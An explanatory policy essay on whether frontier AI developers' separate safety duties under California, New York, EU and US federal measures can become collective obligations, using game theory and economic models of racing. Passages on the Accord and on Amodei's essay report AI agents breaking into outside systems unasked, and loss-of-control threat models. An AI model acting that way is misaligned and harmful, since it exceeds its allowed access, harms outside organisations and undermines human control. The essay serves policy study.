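# Can regulators turn AI developers' separate safety duties into effective collective obligations?

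## What safety duties do AI developers have now?

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China also build large general-purpose models. Governments worry that these companies' models could help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks, or could act outside human control. The companies therefore have safety duties, some in statutes and some in their own promises.

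Almost all of these duties are separate, so one company can fulfil or breach its own regardless of what the others do. But the danger to the public depends on what all of them do. One company's model could help somebody release a pathogen even if four rivals have sound safeguards. A collective obligation would concern what the companies achieve together, and the question for lawmakers is whether a regulator can create one from existing duties.

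Developers' safety duties usually concern catastrophic risk, which California defines in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The Act covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

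This definition covers only one developer and one incident at a time, so it leaves out damage that builds up slowly from many companies' models. The statute also excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form, unless the other source is an AI model of this general kind. A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a competitor's model gives the same one.

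### Moral duties, legal duties and promises

A moral duty binds a company, or the people who run it, whether or not any law enforces it. A legal duty is one that a court or public agency can enforce. A voluntary commitment is a promise the company was not required to make. These categories overlap a good deal. Most people think a sincere promise creates a moral duty to keep it, and a public promise can also gain legal force. American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use runs a legal risk. AI developers' own safety policies began as voluntary commitments. Some contain a competitor clause, which makes the company's commitments depend on what rival developers do.

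The oldest legal duty that applies to AI developers is the general duty of reasonable care under negligence law, a branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs). A company owes this duty to people whom its carelessness could foreseeably injure. To win damages, an injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. How far the duty covers harm that a model's user causes deliberately is still contested.

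In negligence law, courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as decisive. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible because an entire trade can lag behind what prudence requires. An AI developer therefore could not safely defend itself by proving that its rivals were just as careless.

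### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The legislature's reason for acting, stated in the Act's findings, was partly collective: the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

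The Act turned the voluntary practice into a legal duty. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. But the company picks the thresholds, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The section on frameworks does not rule out a competitor clause. It also sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can comply by following a lax framework.

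The reporting duties have more fixed content:

- Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played in them.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
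- A large developer must send the same office summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months.
- No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

California's Attorney General enforces the Act through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025), up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and a negligible share for the biggest.

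The legislature wrote in the preamble's findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The operative sections require each developer to keep its own framework and file its own reports, but no section makes anyone responsible for collective safety.

New York's legislature copied that sentence almost word for word into the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026. The Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). It will then create two tiers of duty. The heavier tier will require large frontier developers to implement, publish and follow safety frameworks (Davis Polk, 2026).

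The amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought it close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the legislature replaced a test based on computing power with the $500 million revenue test for large developers. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended Act still gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend updates to the definitions in that state's Act. New York's department might eventually write more of the content of the duty, although it has not yet had the chance.

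### The European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a special category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk means a risk, specific to the most capable models, that can spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

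These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, sought to delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not the start of this enforcement power. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

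Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to accompany the Act, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while companies that don't sign must show this by other means. Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and explains to the Commission's AI Office why a model meets them. This explanation resembles a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The chapter also encourages signatories to share methods for evaluating models.

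OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the Act's duties, but its rivals know less about how it plans to do so.

### Washington: an order and an accord

No US federal statute imposes safety duties specifically on frontier developers, though several proposals have come before Congress. The United States does have an executive order and a signed promise, both from 2026.

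President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gives federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Because the threshold is based on cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not meet it.

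Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, which would bar companies from training, using or releasing a given kind of model without official permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to participate, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government can evidently put heavy pressure on a single company without a licensing system, and developers will presumably consider that when deciding whether to volunteer.

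The framework's secrecy is a further weakness, because companies can act together only if each has assurance, which means good reason to believe that the others will comply if it does. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the White House to publish the framework. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that the order contains no public definition of a covered model, and that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, without outside validation. A company therefore cannot easily tell what its rivals have agreed to. Outsiders would also struggle to detect regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public.

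The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general.) Its signatories are President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The text runs to two pages and, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It commits each company to four layers of control:

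1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

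The promise about hacking followed recent incidents at three developers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own in testing (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Accord says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". An external auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Because this tests the controls against the company's own intentions, an auditor could pass two companies whose controls differ greatly in strictness. The reports go to each company's own board, and none of the four layers requires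 a company to show them to its competitors or to a regulator.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, also describe its terms as voluntary commitments. Still, six executives signed a public promise that their companies say they will keep whether or not the law ever requires it, and anyone may hold a breach against them. A company that broke the promise would lose some of its reputation, and perhaps the goodwill of the White House.

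### The duties side by side

| Source | Who owes the duty | To whom | What breach costs | Mention of other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law | Any company | People whom it could foreseeably injure | Damages, once harm has happened | Industry practice counts as evidence |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, above all those with revenue over $500 million | The state, for the public | Up to $1 million per violation | Frameworks must cover the use of industry best practices |
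| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers, with the same revenue line | The state, for the public | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | "Collective safety" in the findings |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | The EU, for the public | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall of the model | None in the core safety duties |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | The European Commission | No fine of its own, but weaker proof of compliance with the Act | Encourages shared evaluation methods |
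| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; developers may volunteer | The federal government | No penalty | None for developers |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Customers and the public | Reputation | Regular meetings on standards |

The second column shows that these sources bind different groups of companies. Meta signed the Accord but not the Code, while Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code but not the Accord. Anyone who wanted to build a collective obligation from these sources would first have to decide which companies it would cover.

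### Three forms a collective obligation can take

Suppose three farms drain into one lake, and too much fertiliser in the water will kill the fish. There are three ways to make the farmers' duties collective.

The first is a common rule. The council bans all three farmers from spreading fertiliser within 20 metres of the water, and an inspector checks. Each farmer still looks after a separate strip of land and can follow the rule without the others' help. The arrangement is collective because the same enforceable requirement covers everyone whose conduct affects the lake, so each farmer can count on the others being bound. For AI, a common rule would place the same enforceable requirement on every developer.

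The council could instead set an industry limit. It works out that the lake can absorb 300 kilograms of phosphorus a year and gives each farm a share of 100. A farmer who wants to use more must get part of a neighbour's share, because the total may not rise. The equivalent for AI is a limit on the total risk or activity of all developers, divided among them.

Under joint liability, the council announces that all three farms will pay for the clean-up if the lake is polluted, whoever caused it, but lets the farmers choose their own methods. Each farmer then has a reason to monitor the others. AI companies under joint liability would similarly pay or be held responsible for one another's failures.

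SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to write safety plans, publish them and pay a small fine if they depart from them. These plans may range from careful to recklessly permissive. Under the Accord, each developer will also hire someone to check that its plan is working as the developer intended.

Some entries in the table have a collective element. California's fixed deadlines for reporting incidents are a common rule, though only a procedural one. The EU AI Act comes closer to a collective obligation because it places the same duty to mitigate systemic risk on every provider in the European market and gives one regulator the power to withdraw a model from the market. However, each company initially proposes how much risk is acceptable. Negligence law includes limited joint liability. When several careless parties cause a single injury that cannot be divided between them, courts in some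 American states can make any one of them pay for all of it. Under that doctrine, a developer that took proper care is not liable for a rival's carelessness.

None of the seven sources contains a limit for the industry as a whole. If the number of frontier models doubled next year, the total risk could double too, even if every developer complied with every duty.

The Accord contains one promise that no company can keep alone, which is to meet regularly and work out safety standards and best practices as the signatories' models improve. The signatories did not promise to adopt those standards or practices, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.

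## Why do separate safety duties not add up?

A developer bears the full cost of its caution, but most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose companies A and B each have a new model nearly ready, and thorough testing would take two more months. If A waits, it loses two months of sales from the new model and may lose customers to B. The testing makes A's model less likely to cause a disaster, which protects the public. It also protects B, because a disaster at one company would probably bring lawsuits, bans and lost customers for the whole industry. Economists call these benefits to others externalities.

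Competition adds a further difficulty, because the number of customers A loses by delaying a release depends on what B does. Neither company loses customers to the other if both wait, but A loses the most if B releases at once. A's separate duty gives it no reason to expect B to wait.

### Two kinds of race

Two standard models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, fit this situation. The scores in the tables are invented. They include a company's profits and its own losses from a disaster, but not the harm to the public.

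In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by cutting corners whatever the other does:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| A cuts corners | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If developer B is careful, developer A scores 5 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A scores 1 by cutting corners too and 0 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and score 1, although both would have scored 3 if both had been careful. Knowing for certain that B will be careful wouldn't make A careful, because A then gains 2 points by cutting corners, compared with 1 point when B cuts corners.

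In an assurance game, each company prefers caution if the other is cautious. Only one score has to change. Suppose a company that cuts corners alone now gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers avoid it:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| A cuts corners | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

This game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither company gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both are careful, and in the other, both cut corners. With these scores, A should be careful if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be careful. With more rivals, A needs more confidence in each one. Suppose A benefits from caution only if all four of its rivals are careful, and it thinks each of them, independently, is 80% likely to be. The chance that all four are careful is then only 41%, so A cuts corners.

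A regulator has to do different things in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it has to change the scores. A penalty of more than 2 for cutting corners would make caution the better choice for A in both columns. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, the penalty has to exceed 8. Existing fines look small by this standard. Even the smallest developer that California classes as "large" earns about $83 million in two months, while the maximum fine is $1 million. The EU's maximum fine equals about eleven days' revenue, so the Commission's power to take a model off the market is probably the stronger deterrent.

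In the assurance game, credible information could be enough to keep companies careful. An inspector who showed each company that the others were careful would remove the reason for cutting corners, without fining anyone. The companies' own promises are less credible. In the second table, A does better when B is careful, whatever A intends to do, so A has a motive to promise caution even if it plans to cut corners. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out this weakness of promises in 1990.

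Thomas Schelling, another economist, used ice hockey to show how people can want a rule that they will not follow alone. His paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) describes a professional player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. The player expected that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. The example fits either game, depending on the player's reason. If a helmet narrows his view of the ice, he gains an advantage by leaving it off whatever the others do. If he only fears looking timid, he has no reason to leave it off once everyone else wears one. North America's National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979, and the last player without one retired in 1997.

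It is unclear whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests. The article covered "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Their request is good evidence that many insiders would rather have everyone slow down than have everyone race, but that preference holds in both tables. The games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals were being careful, and no frontier developer has ever been in that position.

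Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield had already argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could push companies to spend too little on safety. They listed five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to something in the tables: more trust that the other company will be careful, a higher score when both are careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that cuts corners alone, and a worse result when both cut corners. A regulator can therefore do a good deal to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by changing the last four, without first winning every company's trust.

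### The price of a month's delay

Payoff tables show the direction of an incentive but not its size. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated the size with an economic model of three competing developers. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. The model covers the "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A developer that reaches the end earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe that starts at any developer wipes out the business of all three. Slower research lowers the danger because it gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability.

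Gan asks how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a developer will accept it. He measures the gain in safety by the fall in cumulative hazard, a running total of danger. In his main case, a catastrophe risk of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. A month's delay worth 8.3% would lower that total by 0.083 and the risk to about 73%.

A developer that delays by a month has two costs:

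- Its profits come later. At the model's discount rate, r, this costs 0.25% a month.
- Its chance of the prize falls. The loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it comes to 2.5% a month.

The total cost is 2.75%. The delay protects all three businesses, but the developer that slows down gets only a third of the benefit. It will therefore accept the delay only if the total benefit is at least three times 2.75%. Gan's formula for this hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, which for three developers is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

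If a common rule slows every developer equally, none falls behind in the race for the prize, and the industry as a whole gets the full benefit to its businesses. The hurdle for waiting is then only r, or 0.25% a month, while a developer acting alone faces a hurdle 33 times as high.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
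| One slows to the common-rule pace and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs by developer | 57% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Race in which each developer counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | Not reported | 33% |
| Race with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

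If only one developer holds back, the risk falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Its rivals slow down a little in response, from 50% to 35%, but keep racing. A voluntary pledge by all three would also fail, because each could gain by speeding up again.

The common rule in the last row is extreme because it would nearly stop capability research and add more than four years to the takeoff period. Gan chose it to maximise the three companies' combined payoff, leaving out the benefits customers would lose and the harm the public would suffer. If politicians would tolerate a delay of only a year, the risk would fall from 75% to 47%, a much smaller gain than the headline fall to 6%.

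In Gan's model, racing developers offset part of the benefit of more safety research by speeding up their capability research. When Gan raised every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the racing developers raised capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the model then allowed, and risk fell to 53.6%. The same amount of safety research under a common rule reduced risk to 4.1%. When he instead made safety research 25% more productive, the developers sped up and risk fell from 75% to 66%. At an unchanged speed, it would have fallen to 63%.

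Gan applied this result to the White House Accord. The Accord's audits may lead companies to take more care, but each company still gains as much from getting ahead. Even if the Accord's four layers became law, each company would still set its own pace. The model cannot measure how well the audits would work.

Contrary to the usual worry about openness, developers in Gan's model would slow to the common-rule pace even without a regulator if they all published their capability findings at once. None could get ahead, and each would share fully in any danger that its research added. Gan calls this an ideal case. In practice, companies would publish late, keep some research back and inform foreign rivals. The model also covers only the danger of losing control over AI, not the risk that a terrorist would use the published findings.

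All these figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set κ at the value that would make them do so. The calculation shows that impatience and shared danger alone would not make developers race that fast when the risk is so large. It can't show how fast they really race, because Gan assumed the speed.

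With a starting risk of 25%, the hurdle drops from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, or about seven times the common rule's. The common rule then reduces risk from 25% to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below a starting risk of about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed speed, because the developers would race faster than that even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that his model needs a higher figure than these general estimates because it assumes a takeoff at full speed. For readers who still accept the survey figures, the direction of his results deserves more weight than their size.

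### When caution can last

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one speed and keeps to it, but real companies watch each other and adjust their speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can do this at any moment. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety work can handle, rises at a constant speed, g, slower than the firms can advance. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

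A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of an all-out race in one number, the effective hazard, and find three regions. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, from one of their examples.

| Effective hazard | What can be stable | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
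| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

"Pacing" here means that both firms advance no faster than the safety threshold. The lower cutoff comes from comparing the outcome when both firms race with the outcome when both pace. When the hazard is below this cutoff, the firms prefer to race because the extra growth is worth more to them than the risk. They face no dilemma between themselves, but their interests conflict with those of the public, whose losses the model leaves out of the firms' calculations. Information about rivals would not slow the firms down, so a regulator would have to make speed less profitable.

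Between the cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game. Both would do better if both paced, but if one will race regardless, the other does better by racing too. In the example, with a hazard of 0.9, a firm that is slightly ahead loses about 1.5% of its value if it slows down for a while against a rival that never does. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a firm gains from a short slowdown even against such a rival, and constant racing is no longer stable.

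Fudenberg and Koh reach a less pessimistic result than Gan does about pledges, mainly because their firms can respond to each other. They show that in the middle region, two firms can keep each other to a safe pace if each threatens to race from then on if the other speeds up. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. They also studied a version in which a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer they stay hidden, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival reacts. In much of the middle region, pacing collapses once this delay passes a certain length.

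This makes models that companies use only internally especially important. California requires companies to send quarterly summaries about these models to a state office, not to rivals. Even if rivals saw the summaries, they would come too late to support the threat if a firm could build a decisive lead within a quarter.

If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leading firm loses so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it races on, even with the pacing strategy available. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. But when Fudenberg and Koh assumed that danger rises in proportion to how far the firms exceed the threshold, racing remained a possible outcome even with safety advancing almost as fast as the firms could advance. Their results cover two firms, and pacing is presumably harder to sustain among five.

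### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic gave up a safety promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy, because of the same problem. Since 2023 it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. In the introduction to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

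An appendix lists three situations in which rivals' conduct does trigger a commitment. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
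- Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, again delaying if necessary.
- A competitor has found a better safeguard. If the improvement is significant and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

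A company in an assurance game should match careful competitors, as Anthropic commits to do. The appendix doesn't settle what Anthropic would do in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is the case people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to its own judgment at the time. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A commitment that requires strong evidence about *all* competitors could fail to take effect because one of them was secretive.

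Anthropic does set requirements for using the excuse that other developers are just as dangerous. If the industry's risk is high and the company relies on its own contribution being relatively small, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. These requirements are a real check within one company, but they cannot prevent five companies from each concluding, correctly, that the other four would be dangerous anyway.

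Anthropic argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Gan's calculation gives some support to critics of the change. In his main case, one developer's restraint lowers the risk from 75% to 57%, and few safety measures achieve as much. But his model leaves out the benefit rivals might get from a careful company's safety research, which is a large part of Anthropic's argument. He also found that, for small steps, rivals may speed up when the prize is small compared with the value of their existing businesses. The case for keeping the old promise was therefore stronger than Anthropic's introduction suggests, but not conclusive.

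Other developers wrote competitor clauses earlier, and theirs are looser in some respects. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it set no test for deciding when they had.

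Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 includes a comparison with other models in its definition of danger. Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the company could not reduce the risk. A model that only matched what a rival already offered might not count as unique.

If one developer had released a dangerous model with no safeguards while all these texts were in force, OpenAI could have relaxed its requirements, DeepMind could have declined to adopt some of its protocols, and Meta's next model would have been less likely to reach the point where development stops. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would not have applied. Each clause is reasonable for a company that cannot control the others, but together they let the least careful developer weaken everyone's commitments. A common rule would remove the condition that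 triggers these clauses.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers must also collectively slow the growth of their models' capabilities (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors and progress had become drastically faster. The other was that a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

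The incident had already led OpenAI to pause model training, according to comments by its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported by Axios. So a developer does sometimes stop without a rule requiring it, at least briefly and after an alarming incident.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for other developers. Outside evaluators provide the information that developers need in an assurance game, while limits on progress also address a prisoner's dilemma if somebody enforces them. Amodei thought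 that even one or two extra years before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

Rivals responded warmly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, posted "Dario is right", and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering a slowdown. These statements were easy to make because neither man bound his company to anything.

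Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His suspicion has a theoretical basis in Gan's model, where a rule that slows everyone equally leaves the order of arrival unchanged, which benefits whoever is ahead. This is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary. OpenAI had similarly argued in June that democratic governments, and "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

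Amodei still believes that a careful company can influence others to follow its example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, the labour market already lowers the reward for cutting corners. However, the evidence is his own account, and it concerns practices that a company can copy fairly easily. It doesn't show that companies would give up months of lead, and he calls for legislation in the same essay.

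Amodei also announced that Anthropic would voluntarily try out a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, and would delay one run of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delayed run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. The 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout the takeoff period, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would put it off by about two months. Lifland considers even that too short and would prefer an immediate pause in AI research and development.

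Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some of the most useful coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

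## Could rival developers bind one another without a regulator?

Rival companies could try to solve the problem themselves by making parallel public promises or signing a contract with one another. AI developers have made parallel promises at least twice, and researchers have scored the results.

### The record of voluntary promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was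 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero doesn't prove that a company's security was poor, because Wang and colleagues could count only what companies disclosed. But a company that wants assurance about its rivals also has to rely on what they disclose.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies (later 20) promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the risk below them. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of the resulting frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best parts of all 12 frameworks would still have scored only 52%.

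The companies never agreed to meet the 65 criteria, so those low scores do not mean they broke a promise. The Seoul text, like California's later law, let each company choose its own thresholds.

The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice, which it made a condition of membership. At first the code had no independent checks and no real penalties.

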